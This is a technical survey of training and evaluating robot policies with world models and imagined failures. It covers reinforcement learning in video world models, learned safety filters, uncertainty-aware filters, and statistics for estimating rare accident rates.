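Software that trains a robot usually can't get the state of objects or physical parameters from a world model. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang and colleagues checked 163 papers that present world models and found only six whose models let a user look up either while running.

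### Adding a physics simulator or touch

A physics simulator calculates forces and speeds, so some researchers combine one with a video model. In *Robot Learning from a Physical World Model*, Mao, He and colleagues (2025) start from a photograph with depth measurements and have Veo 3 generate a video of the task. Software estimates the depth of each frame, builds 3D models of the objects and places them in a simulator. The robot then practices in the simulator, trying to move the objects as they move in the video. This improved a real robot's accuracy on ordinary tasks.

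Such a system could calculate how hard a falling box hits the floor. But a vision-language model assigns the box's mass and friction based only on the kind of object, so a box of books and a box of pillows would get the same weight. An engineer could run the simulation with a range of weights instead. The system also describes each object's motion by its position and orientation, which works for a pan but not for spraying oil or breaking glass.

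The simulator can be wrong as well. *GAUGE* includes tests of three physics engines with measured properties and otherwise default settings. Isaac Sim predicted a block sliding on a turntable to within the normal variation between real trials. For a bouncing ball, even the best engine's error was about 16 times that variation, and for soft foam the errors were roughly ten times as large. Impacts and soft materials both matter when a robot hits a person. The benchmark doesn't cover fluids, so it provides no evidence about hot oil.

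Simulated videos can also improve the video model itself. *PhysResponse* trained one model on some of its 72,000 simulated videos, and the model's typical error in gravity fell from 95% to 69%. Success on pairs like the fast and slow book rose from 0% to 15% with one style of prompt, but changed little or fell with another. More accurate motion does not guarantee the right outcome, especially when the outcome depends on a small difference in speed.

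A different approach is to learn a 3D world model that predicts touch as well as appearance. In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues represent the scene as particles, some of which carry readings from touch sensors. They trained policies entirely inside this model to handle cloth, insert a plug and push a block, then ran them on real robots.

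Touch readings could help distinguish light contact from hard contact. But the model predicts changes only inside a fixed workspace and treats the rest of the room as static or predictable by simple rules, so oil that sprays outside the workspace would have no effect there. The touch predictions also come from recorded contacts, and recordings of towels and plugs contain little information about the force on a trapped finger.

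## Training robots on imagined failures

A robot can learn from an imagined failure even if the video leaves out forces and injuries. In reinforcement learning, the failure counts as a bad result, so the robot becomes less likely to repeat the movements that led to it. The failure can also be a starting point for practicing recovery, or help identify the situations from which the robot can no longer avoid an accident.

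### One round of practice in Prophet

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* introduces the world model Prophet and uses it to train vision-language-action models. In its tests with a real robot arm, a round of training has four steps:

1. The policy receives a photograph of the table, the arm's position and an instruction, and outputs a short sequence of movements.
2. Prophet generates the video that would follow, 20 frames at a time, with up to 60 earlier frames as context. The policy receives the last frame and chooses its next movements. This repeats for about 100 steps.
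3. A VLM looks at 20 frames from the finished run and judges five times whether the robot succeeded. The majority verdict becomes the reward R, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. Software compares the rewards of a group of eight runs and adjusts the policy.

The comparison gives each run a score, its advantage A:

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

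If two of eight runs succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each failure about −0.6. The update maximizes the average of this quantity over all movements:

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) × A )

Here, r is the probability of a movement under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Training tends to raise r when the advantage is positive and lower it when the advantage is negative. The clip function holds r between two limits near 1, so large changes to a movement's probability in one update bring no extra benefit. A penalty also keeps the policy close to the version that learned from demonstrations.

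In this scheme, the policy learns from a failure only if other runs in its group succeed, because when all eight runs fail, every advantage is zero. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar update and discards groups whose runs all have the same result. An imagined kitchen in which the robot always drops the knife is therefore useless for this kind of training until the robot sometimes holds on to it.

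The advantage also applies to the whole run, so if the robot grasps a bowl correctly and then drops it, the grasp gets the same negative advantage as the drop. Over many runs this tends to even out, because successful runs contain correct grasps too.

The Prophet team tested the method with three policies on four tasks: putting a bottle in a box, a bowl on a plate and a cube in a bowl, and pulling a tissue out of its box. Each policy first learned from 200 demonstrations per task, then received 100 updates inside Prophet, which started its imagined runs from 20 photographs per task. The team tested each policy before and after these updates in 60 real trials per task. The success rate of π0.5 rose from 52.1% to 82.1%, and the other two policies improved by similar amounts.

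### Near misses and a second round

Optimism bias is especially noticeable when the gripper barely misses an object. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) address this with near successes, runs that almost complete the task but fail because the gripper is slightly out of place. They first trained a world model on 35,000 simulated clips that included both successes and failures. For each new task, they added about 50 successes and 50 near successes.

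Their world model also predicts the reward, so it doesn't need a separate VLM as a judge. Training minimizes:

loss = video loss + λ × Σₜ (r̂ₜ − rₜ)²

Here r̂ₜ is the predicted reward at time t, rₜ is the recorded reward, and λ sets the weight of the reward term in the loss. Because the same network predicts both video and reward, training it on reward also pushes its video predictions to distinguish a grasp from a near miss.

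A policy that improves starts to make different mistakes, which the world model may not have learned to predict. Liu and colleagues therefore repeat the whole process:

1. Record successes and near successes on the robot.
2. Train the world model on the recordings.
3. Train the policy inside the world model.
4. Run the new policy on the robot, add its successes and failures to the recordings, and return to step 2.

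In WMPO, the policy likewise makes 128 real runs, and the world model learns from them before the policy trains in it. Zhu and colleagues found that the model simulated failures poorly without these runs.

The table shows the results on physical robots. "Before" is the policy after it has learned from demonstrations.

| System and task | Before | After | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, four tasks, VLA-Adapter | 35.8% | 60.4% | 240 |
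| Prophet, four tasks, π0.5 | 52.1% | 82.1% | 240 |
| Prophet, four tasks, OpenVLA-OFT | 35.4% | 62.9% | 240 |
| World-VLA-Loop, put a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7%, then 50.0% after a second round | 30 |
| World-VLA-Loop, push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0%, then 53.3% after a second round | 30 |
| WMPO, fit a square onto a stick | 53% | 70% | 30 |

Chance does not plausibly explain Prophet's gains, but the other results are less certain. World-VLA-Loop raised successes on the cup task from 4 in 30 to 11 and then 15. The overall gain is probably real, but chance could easily explain the increase from 11 to 15, as it could WMPO's increase from 16 successes to 21.

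### Learning from failure or just practicing more

All of these policies practiced more than the versions they started from, practiced from more starting positions, and received rewards for finishing the task. The gains show that practice in a world model works, but not how much of the benefit comes from the failures.

To compare with WMPO, Zhu and colleagues trained another policy on the same 128 real runs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of a success and a failure without a world model. This policy succeeded in 18 of 30 real trials, compared with 16 for the original policy and 21 for WMPO. The differences are clearer in simulation, where the average success rate over four tasks was 33.6% for the original policy, 37.3% with DPO and 47.1% with WMPO. Since DPO had the same recorded failures, having failures in the data can't explain WMPO's advantage. WMPO's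 policy benefited from trying again in the world model, where it could generate new failures and successes.

Training on imagined successes alone can also produce a large gain. In *Ctrl-World*, Guo and colleagues let π0.5 act in their world model, then trained the policy to imitate only the successful runs. Its success rate on tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. StressDream instead uses imagined failures to decide which real demonstrations should count less.

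Some of Prophet's improvement also seems to come from reinforcing rare successes. In the demonstrations for the bowl task, the gripper always approached from the left. The original π0.5 policy occasionally tried the right side but usually failed. After practicing in Prophet with reinforcement learning, it consistently approached from the right. Failed approaches from the left may also have contributed by making that movement less likely, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

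In a simulation test, the Prophet team trained π0.5 to put a carrot on a plate for one round, then started later rounds from scenes in which the policy had received low rewards. Success rose from 29.2% before training to 43.0% after the first round, and then to 45.8% and 54.2% in the later rounds. The team didn't run the same number of additional rounds with randomly chosen scenes, so the later gains could have come from extra practice rather than the choice of scenes.

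World-VLA-Loop includes an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. Without near successes in the training data, the share of the world model's videos that showed the correct outcome fell from 92% to 60% and from 90% to 66% on two simulated tasks, and from 90% to 54% on the real robot. This is good evidence that near successes make the world model more accurate. But Liu and colleagues did not train a policy in the less accurate model, so the effect on the robot's performance is unknown.

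In their second round, the policy starts again from its original version, so any real improvement over the first round should come from the better world model. But that model had learned from new successes as well as new failures, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the failures either.

A direct test would train two policies from one set of imagined runs, one on all the runs and the other on only the successes. The experiments with Prophet, World-VLA-Loop and WMPO do not include this comparison.

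### Recovering after a mistake

Someone who wants a robot to learn recoveries could start the imagined runs just after something has gone wrong, for example with a cup tipped against the edge of a plate. The policy would then maximize:

average over failed situations s of P(success | the run starts in s)

A world model suits this kind of practice because software can restart a run from the same frame many times, whereas in the real world a person would have to tip the cup again in exactly the same way. The reward and update can stay the same. If someone knows the right correction, the policy can instead learn to imitate it, much as Dream2Fix's recovery model learned to write corrections for failed grasps.

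Prophet, World-VLA-Loop and WMPO all start their imagined runs at the beginning of a task, so a policy can learn to recover from a mistake in these runs only if it makes one and then completes the task in the same run. In a simulated example reported by Zhu and colleagues, the robot had to fit a square onto a stick. When the square hit the stick, the original policy kept pushing until time ran out. The policy trained with WMPO lifted the square, realigned it and fitted it onto the stick, although the demonstrations contained no such correction.

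This is a promising sign that imagined mistakes can teach recovery, but Zhu and colleagues do not report how often the robot collided or recovered. Successful runs did become shorter, which is consistent with the policy having learned not to get stuck, since running out of time counts as a failure.

The reward in these methods depends only on whether the robot completes the task. A run with a collision and a recovery gets the same reward as one without a collision, so training does little to discourage harmless bumps. That is acceptable when the object is a plastic square, but the reward for a robot working near people would also need to penalize collisions.

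### Working backward from a spill

A safety filter is a program that checks a policy's next action and replaces it if it is too dangerous. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents one that learns inside a world model. The robot in the paper handled an open bag of Skittles and was supposed to keep the candy in the bag.

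If the robot yanks the closed end of the bag upward, there is a moment when all the candy is still inside but nothing the robot does can prevent a spill. A filter that waits for visible candy on the table acts too late. The method therefore calculates a safety value V for each of the world model's latent states z:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

The function ℓ is negative if the failure has already happened and positive otherwise. The researchers trained it on images they had labeled by hand. The state the world model predicts after action a is z′. The max picks the robot's safest action, and the min makes a later failure count even if the present looks fine.

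The calculation works backward from the failure, as in this simplified example:

| Situation | ℓ | Where the robot's actions can lead | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy on the table | −1 | The spill has already happened | −1 |
| Bag tipped too far | 1 | Only to candy on the table | −1 |
| Bag half lifted | 1 | To a bag tipped too far, or back to the table | 1 |

The bag that has tipped too far gets min(1, −1) = −1, although nothing has spilled yet. The half-lifted bag gets 1 because the robot can still put it down. A real scene has too many possible states to list in a table, so a neural network learns to approximate V from imagined runs. A second network learns the safest action in each state.

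While the robot is working, the filter applies a simple rule:

- If V(z′) after the policy's chosen action is above a small threshold, carry out that action.
- Otherwise, carry out the safest action instead.

In a simulated test, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one run, V was negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and they had fallen over completely by step 28. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen red block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

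For the candy bag, the world model learned from 1,300 real recordings. In 1,000 of them the robot moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag safely, and in 150 it spilled candy. So the imagined spills depended on real ones, which were easy and harmless to produce.

Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained an unsafe policy on demonstrations in which the robot lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the candy inside. With an open bag, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single piece of candy. A better policy spilled one piece in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The reduction from 11 to 4 is unlikely to be due to chance, but 15 runs are too few to measure its size precisely.

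The researchers also replayed a movement known to cause a spill, using other bags. The filter still prevented a spill with green and purple Skittles bags and with a different tabletop. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. With the classic M&M's, it intervened too late. The world model had to predict how each bag would move as well as recognize it as a bag of candy.

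### Treating the unknown as a failure

A filter like this can only be as reliable as the world model's predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a toy car whose world model was trained without any recordings of the car entering a forbidden area. When the imagined car drives into that area, it jumps to a safe place, so the filter would learn that driving there is harmless.

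Their method, UNISafe, counts very uncertain predictions as failures. It trains five to ten small networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree:

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H measures how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, u is zero, because they agree that the outcome is random. If each network is confident but they predict different outcomes, u is large, which suggests that the training data didn't cover this situation. The filter then replaces ℓ in the recursion with:

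min{ ℓ(z), κ × (ε − u) }

Because κ is positive, this value is negative whenever u exceeds the threshold ε. The recursion treats such a state like a spill and steers the robot away from actions that would lead to it.

The threshold, ε, comes from recordings that the networks have not trained on. In a test with the block-stacking game Jenga, Seo and colleagues used 30 such recordings and set ε so that about 90% of similar recordings should have no more than a tenth of their steps above it. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but can't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones, since the recordings contain no examples of them.

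In the Jenga test, a robot arm had to pull a block out of a tower without making it collapse. The world model learned from 720 recordings, 90 of which showed failures. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 movements that had brought the tower down. The failure rate was 8% with UNISafe and 82% with a filter that ignored uncertainty.

This is the largest safety improvement among these robot experiments, and 50 trials are enough to be confident it is real. But the test used fixed movements that had all ended in collapse, and a filter can do well on those by holding the arm back. The test didn't measure how often the robot would still finish a normal turn.

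A simulated test measured both. A robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, starting from 1,000 different positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ignores uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Learns from successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Also counts randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

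The version trained only on successes comes close to the missing ablation. Without examples of failure, it had to treat everything unfamiliar as dangerous, and it failed more often than UNISafe. But it also had only half as many recordings, which may explain some of the difference.

Seo and colleagues found clearer evidence with a toy car. They started with 1,000 recordings of a car that never entered a forbidden circle, then added recordings of random driving, some of which entered it. They averaged the filter's accuracy on safe and unsafe situations, so guessing would score 0.50. UNISafe scored 0.84 without any random driving and 0.93 with 10 recordings of it. Those 10 recordings added only 1% more data, so quantity alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. The random recordings also contained more varied steering, but the result suggests that a few examples of failure can help much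 more than additional successes. With 500 random recordings, the filter that ignored uncertainty caught up with UNISafe at 0.97.

This evidence is about filters, which learn where a failure begins, so it leaves open whether imagined failures improve a policy that learns to complete a task by reinforcement learning.

### Legged robots, drones and surgery

There is much less evidence for robots that can fall, fly or cut. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot's policy inside a world model that kept learning from the robot's real movements. In about an hour, the robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk. When the researchers began to push it, it learned within 10 minutes to withstand the pushes or get back on its feet. Practice in a world model can therefore teach a real robot to recover, but this robot had to experience real pushes first,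 so the result doesn't show that such practice can prepare a robot for a fall that nobody has recorded.

Pinto and colleagues trained simulated walkers against an adversary, using a physics simulator instead of a world model. Amigo and colleagues used a world model to train a real humanoid to lift a box rather than to survive a fall.

Physics simulators partly explain this gap. They calculate the motion of rigid legs and bodies fairly well, so engineers can easily simulate thousands of falls. Simulators also suit drones, since engineers can write down the basic equations of flight. A learned model is more useful when the ground is soft or the robot carries something that shifts.

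In principle, surgery would be a better use for world models, because soft tissue and bleeding are hard to simulate. Collecting real failures is also least acceptable in surgery, and a wrong prediction could do the most harm there. It is hard to find published evidence that training on imagined failures makes real drones or surgical robots safer.

Results from robot arms may not carry over to other kinds of robots. If even the safest action leads to a very uncertain prediction, UNISafe can stop the robot and wait for a person. An arm bolted to a table can usually stop safely, but a drone that switches off its motors falls, and a walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall too.

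### When the imagined result is wrong

A world model that overestimates how often actions succeed can teach a policy actions that fail on the real robot. In World-VLA-Loop, the cube-pushing policy learned during the first round to move in front of the cube, because the world model mispredicted the result of that movement. Recordings from the real robot exposed the error, and the world model learned from them before the second round.

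Prophet's videos contain a subtler example. People occasionally adjusted an object by hand while recording the demonstrations, and Prophet sometimes generates similar adjustments. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* presents this as a sign of how faithfully the model has learned, but it is a risk for training. If the tissue box shifts into a better position by itself, the policy can receive a reward for a movement that would fail without help.

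The judge can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that their predicted rewards matched the real outcome in about 87% of test runs. At that rate, a group of eight runs would contain about one wrong verdict on average. In the example with two successes in eight, mistaking a failure for a success would change that run's advantage from −0.6 to 1.3, so the update would make the failed actions more likely.

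An imagined failure that would not really happen can make the robot needlessly cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on a toy car that only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter classified situations as unsafe if the car had to turn right to avoid a collision. In the block test, the filter that counted randomness as uncertainty had the lowest failure rate but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

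A policy trained in a world model may attempt movements that fail on the real robot, or avoid movements that would succeed. The first kind of error is more dangerous, but the second may be harder to discover, because recordings show the failures of attempted movements but not that an avoided movement would have worked. Feeding the policy's own runs back into the world model, as World-VLA-Loop does, therefore corrects the first kind better than the second. Finding the second kind requires deliberately testing some of the avoided movements, in a physics simulator or with harmless objects.

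## Measuring whether a robot has become more robust

Whether practice on imagined failures has made a robot more robust depends on what "robust" means. It can refer to at least four different improvements:

- The robot succeeds more often in ordinary conditions, such as putting the usual cup on the usual plate.
- It succeeds more often in changed conditions, such as under blue light or with an unfamiliar cup.
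- It causes fewer dangerous events, whether or not it finishes the task.
- The robot, or a program watching it, detects failures more reliably or recovers from them more often.

A robot can improve in one of these ways and get worse in another. A robot that refuses to touch knives will cut fewer people but also finish fewer tasks. He et al. saw a milder conflict in a simulator of two-armed robots. Extra training that concentrated on risky situations raised the policy's overall failure rate from 14.4% to 16.3%. The rate fell to 13.3% when they used the retrained policy only where the predicted risk was high and the original policy elsewhere.

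### Which improvement each study tested

The table groups the main training studies by the kind of improvement they measured. Trial counts are per version of the policy, filter or detector.

| Improvement | Study | Test setting | Trials | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | StressDream | Real arm, six tasks | 120 | Same demonstrations, equally weighted |
| Ordinary conditions | Prophet | Real arm, four tasks | 240 | Same policy before practice |
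| Ordinary conditions | World-VLA-Loop | Real arm, two tasks | 30 per task | Same policy before practice |
| Ordinary conditions | WMPO | Real arm, one task | 30 | Policy before practice, and one trained on the same real runs without a world model |
| Ordinary conditions | He and colleagues | Real arm, one task | 50 | Same amount of randomly collected data |
| Changed conditions | Goel and colleagues | Real arm, deformed plugs | 40 per shape | Same policy before extra training |
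| Fewer dangerous events | Nakamura and colleagues | Real arm, open candy bag | 15 | Same policy without the filter |
| Fewer dangerous events | UNISafe | Real arm, Jenga tower | 50 | Filter that ignores uncertainty |
| Detection | FailureGen | Recordings of a real robot | 36 failures, 41 clean recordings | Detectors trained on the same real recordings |
| Recovery | Dream2Fix | Real arm, after a failure | 50 on each of two sets | Existing vision-language model |

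Most of these trials measured ordinary task success. Neither Goel and colleagues nor He and colleagues used a video world model. The closest result for video world models in changed conditions is Ctrl-World's improvement on unfamiliar objects and instructions. The "dangerous" events were spilled candy and a collapsed tower of wooden blocks, which are sensible substitutes but much less serious than injuries.

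### What a fair comparison requires

Both versions of a robot should have the same real data and the same amount of training. Seo and colleagues nearly meet this standard, because their two policies learned from the same demonstrations. However, the world model that set the weights had also learned from recordings of all six tasks, including failures. A stricter test would also train the comparison policy on the successful recordings among them. In Santhosh and colleagues' experiment, the detector trained with generated clips scored higher than the better of the two comparison detectors. Longer training can't explain this, because it received only 295 training updates and the comparison detector received 400.

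The test should include kinds of hazard that are missing from the generated training data. FailureGen's detector was trained and tested on the same three kinds of failure: missed pickups, slipped pickups and handover drops. Training it on generated clips of only the first two and testing it on handover drops would show whether the clips help it detect kinds of failure they don't show.

A policy trained in a world model also needs to be tested outside it, on a real robot or in an independent simulator. *DreamX-Phi 1.0* (2026) describes one such test, the WorldArena 2.0 benchmark. The organizers give every entry the same starting policy and reward model. The policy trains in the team's submitted world model, then is tested on new episodes in a separate physics simulator. The only task is adjusting a bottle, but the same design would work for hazards.

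Reports of prevented accidents should also give the number of needless refusals and false alarms. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, set their alarm's thresholds using successful runs. The alarm goes off only if the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its planned actions are also uncertain. An alarm is of little use after the accident, so *ActProbe* (2026) is sensible to judge detectors on both accuracy and earliness. Tests should also include ordinary tasks, because training on failures can make a robot worse at them, as CureWM's brief training did for opening a drawer.

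### Comparing 33 detected failures with 28

FailureGen's detector caught 33 of 36 failures, and the better detector trained only on real recordings caught 28. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two detectors were equally good. They missed 11 failures between them, in 72 attempts. The chance that a particular detector would have three or fewer of those misses is:

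P = Σₓ₌₀³ C(36, x) × C(36, 11 − x) / C(72, 11) ≈ 0.094

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Counting gaps in either direction doubles the result to 0.19, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large almost one time in five. The detection rates differ by 13.9 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −3 to +31 points.

Fisher's test treats the detectors as if they had watched different failures, but both watched the same 36. A paired test, McNemar's exact test, uses only the failures that one detector caught and the other missed. Santhosh and colleagues don't report this breakdown, but their totals leave only four possibilities:

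| Caught only with generated clips | Caught only without them | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.180 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.227 |

Even in the most favorable case, the p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The false alarms give the same p-value of 0.063, since the detector trained with generated clips had none in the 41 clean recordings and the other had false alarms in five. The detector trained with generated clips did better on both measures, and the two results come mostly from different recordings, so an improvement is likely but not certain. If the true detection rates are 92% and 78%, a test that used separate failures for each detector would need about 100 failures per detector to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

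### How many runs without an accident are enough

Suppose a robot completes n independent runs without an accident. If its true accident rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the record rules out any rate for which that chance is below 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If a robot completes n runs without an accident, the 95% upper confidence bound on its accident rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without an accident, or 50 hours at one minute per run. If one accident happens, the test needs about 4,700 runs. Robot tests commonly have 20 runs, and even if none of them ends in an accident, the accident rate could still be almost 14%.

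Showing that training has reduced a rare risk takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, a team would need about 47,000 runs of each version. Simulation allowed He and colleagues to run a test on this scale with a four-legged robot. From about 120,000 runs per version, many on deliberately risky terrain, they estimated that failures fell from 3.6 to 1.5 per 10,000 ordinary runs. Failures included getting stuck as well as falls and hard collisions.

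The runs must also resemble the robot's actual use. Three thousand accident-free runs at one empty table are little evidence that the robot is safe in a kitchen with a child in it. Accident-free runs inside a world model only put an upper bound on the accident rate in that model.

### From wet floors to an overall failure rate

A team that generates many dangerous scenes can correct for having too many of them if it knows how often each condition occurs:

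overall failure rate = Σ (share of tasks with the condition × failure rate in that condition)

Suppose a robot fails in 30% of generated scenes with a wet floor, and 1 task in 500 involves a wet floor. Wet floors then add 0.30 × 1/500 = 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. If they occurred in 1 task in 50, they would add 0.6 points.

If 0.2% of a robot's runs are on wet floors and training cuts the failure rate there from 30% to 10%, the overall failure rate falls by only 0.04 percentage points, which is too small for an ordinary robot test to detect. If the same training raises the failure rate on dry floors from 5% to 5.1%, the robot fails more often overall. The training could still be worthwhile if the wet-floor failures are falls onto people and the dry-floor failures are dropped cups. It is therefore better to report dangerous events separately from ordinary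 failures.

Reweighting also makes the result less precise. In He and colleagues' test with a real arm, the policy had to put a banana on a plate from positions chosen to be risky. They weighted the 50 trials to correct for this choice. The effective number of trials was:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 12.4

The 50 trials therefore gave about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. The estimated failure rate was 3.7% with their method (95% interval 1.3% to 6.6%) and 8.5% for a policy trained on randomly collected data (4.6% to 13.1%). Both policies handed over to the original policy in low-risk scenes. The interval for the difference ran from 0 to 9.9 percentage points, so the improvement is likely but its size is very uncertain.

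He and colleagues know the normal frequencies because they defined them. Their software generated 10,000 possible arrangements of the banana and plate, and they gave each the same normal probability. The frequencies in a real kitchen may differ from those in the experiment.

Video world models seldom provide the frequencies needed for this calculation. When an engineer edits a puddle into the first image, the model predicts what happens next but doesn't estimate how often floors are wet. A model that generates whole scenes reflects how often wet floors appear in its training videos, and people may be more likely to film a flooded kitchen than a dry one. Filtering can change the frequencies again, because a verifier may reject a larger share of splashes than of dry landings.

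Reweighting also can't correct for a hazard that never appears. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) likewise points out that reweighting helps with actions that are rare in the data but not with actions that are absent.

Frequencies have to come from outside the world model, for example from the logs of working robots. Wet floors are much easier to record than accidents because no accident has to happen first. If a log of 10,000 tasks contains 20 wet floors, the 95% interval for the expected number is about 12 to 31. With a 30% failure rate, wet floors would then add between 0.04 and 0.09 percentage points to the overall failure rate. This range does not account for any error in the 30% figure.

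### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

World models can overestimate or underestimate how often a robot succeeds. The Veo simulator predicted success rates that were too low, while *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that two other models made tasks easier than they were. In *DreamTrue* (2026), training a world model on counterfactual examples cut its average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator. An error of 7.1 points is still more than 100 times the wet-floor contribution.

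A team can measure the error with a few real trials and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim that does this. The team draws n + N scenes at random and tests the policy on all of them in simulation. It then picks n of the scenes at random and tests those on the real robot too. The estimate is:

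estimated real score = average of f over all n + N scenes + average of (Y − f) over the n paired scenes

Here f is the simulated score for a scene and Y is the real one, both between 0 and 1. Suppose the policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In the 60 scenes that the team also tests on hardware, it succeeds 39 times in simulation and 33 times in reality. The simulator overestimates success by 6/60, or 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the real success rate is 60%.

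SureSim also calculates a confidence interval that is valid for small samples. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate, but the scenes must be drawn independently from the conditions the team cares about, and every real scene needs a simulated counterpart. Choosing only the most alarming scenes for the real trials would make the interval invalid.

The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts the result in each scene. If real and simulated scores both have variance σ² and correlation ρ, then:

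variance of (Y − f) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

This is smaller than σ², the variance of the real scores alone, only if ρ is above 0.5. With many simulated trials and ρ below 0.5, the interval is wider than one computed from the real scores alone.

Badithela and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They took a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and tested it with other objects, 60 of them both in simulation and on a real robot, and 700 more only in simulation. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, and the 90% interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. They estimate that this saved more than 25% of the real trials. For a version of the vision-language-action model π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. There was no saving in an easier set of starting positions, where the correlation was about −0.05.

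These savings are useful, but a 16-point interval is still wide. The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory, because the 700 additional objects came from an online library and may differ from the real ones in ways that affect the robot.

### Using a video world model in the same way

Badithela and colleagues used a physics simulator and left video world models to future work. Pairing a real run with a generated one should be easier with a video world model. Yang's *WorldGym* starts each generated run from a single real image, so a team could photograph a scene, run the policy there and then give the photograph to the world model.

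It is unclear whether this would save real trials, because researchers usually test how well a world model predicts success rates across policies, while SureSim needs predictions of which scenes a single policy will fail in. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, for example, reports a correlation of 0.983 between real and predicted success rates for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions. That result shows that the world model can be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones.

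The team would also have to measure the correction again for each new policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a modeling error. Training against imagined failures could produce such a policy.

### Other ways to combine the trials

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, scale the simulated scores before using them, so a weak correlation does no harm in theory. With n paired trials and k additional simulated ones, the variance of their estimate is:

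(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)) × variance of the real scores

With many simulated trials, a correlation of 0.7 between simulated and real results reduces the variance of the performance estimate by up to 49%, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by at most 9%. Badithela and colleagues found that this approach can produce confidence intervals that are too narrow when there are few real trials, so SureSim is the better choice for supporting a safety claim.

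Pairing is sometimes impractical because nobody knows the exact position of every object. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict success from the first image of a scene, using 5,000 simulated runs and 100 real runs of a block-stacking task. They then applied the network to 200 more photographs of real scenes and used the real runs to correct its predictions. The resulting estimates consistently had lower variance than estimates from the 100 real runs alone.

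*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses 3D reconstructions of real scenes and the same type of correction as SureSim. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) develops an alternative based on the mathematics of betting. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) addresses which camera angles, table heights and object positions to test when a team can run only 100 real trials.

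SureSim, Sim2Val and X4Val estimate average performance, which rare accidents barely affect. The Sim2Val paper says that rare, severe outcomes and known failure modes need separate testing, and the X4Val paper leaves measures of such outcomes to future work.

A team could apply SureSim to a single hazard. For example, it could wet the floor, run 60 real trials with a robot that can't hurt anyone, and combine them with many generated ones. The resulting interval for the failure rate on wet floors might be 16 percentage points wide. If wet floors do occur in 1 in 500 tasks, the interval for their contribution to the overall failure rate would be only 0.03 points wide. Waiting for 60 wet floors to occur naturally would take about 30,000 tasks.
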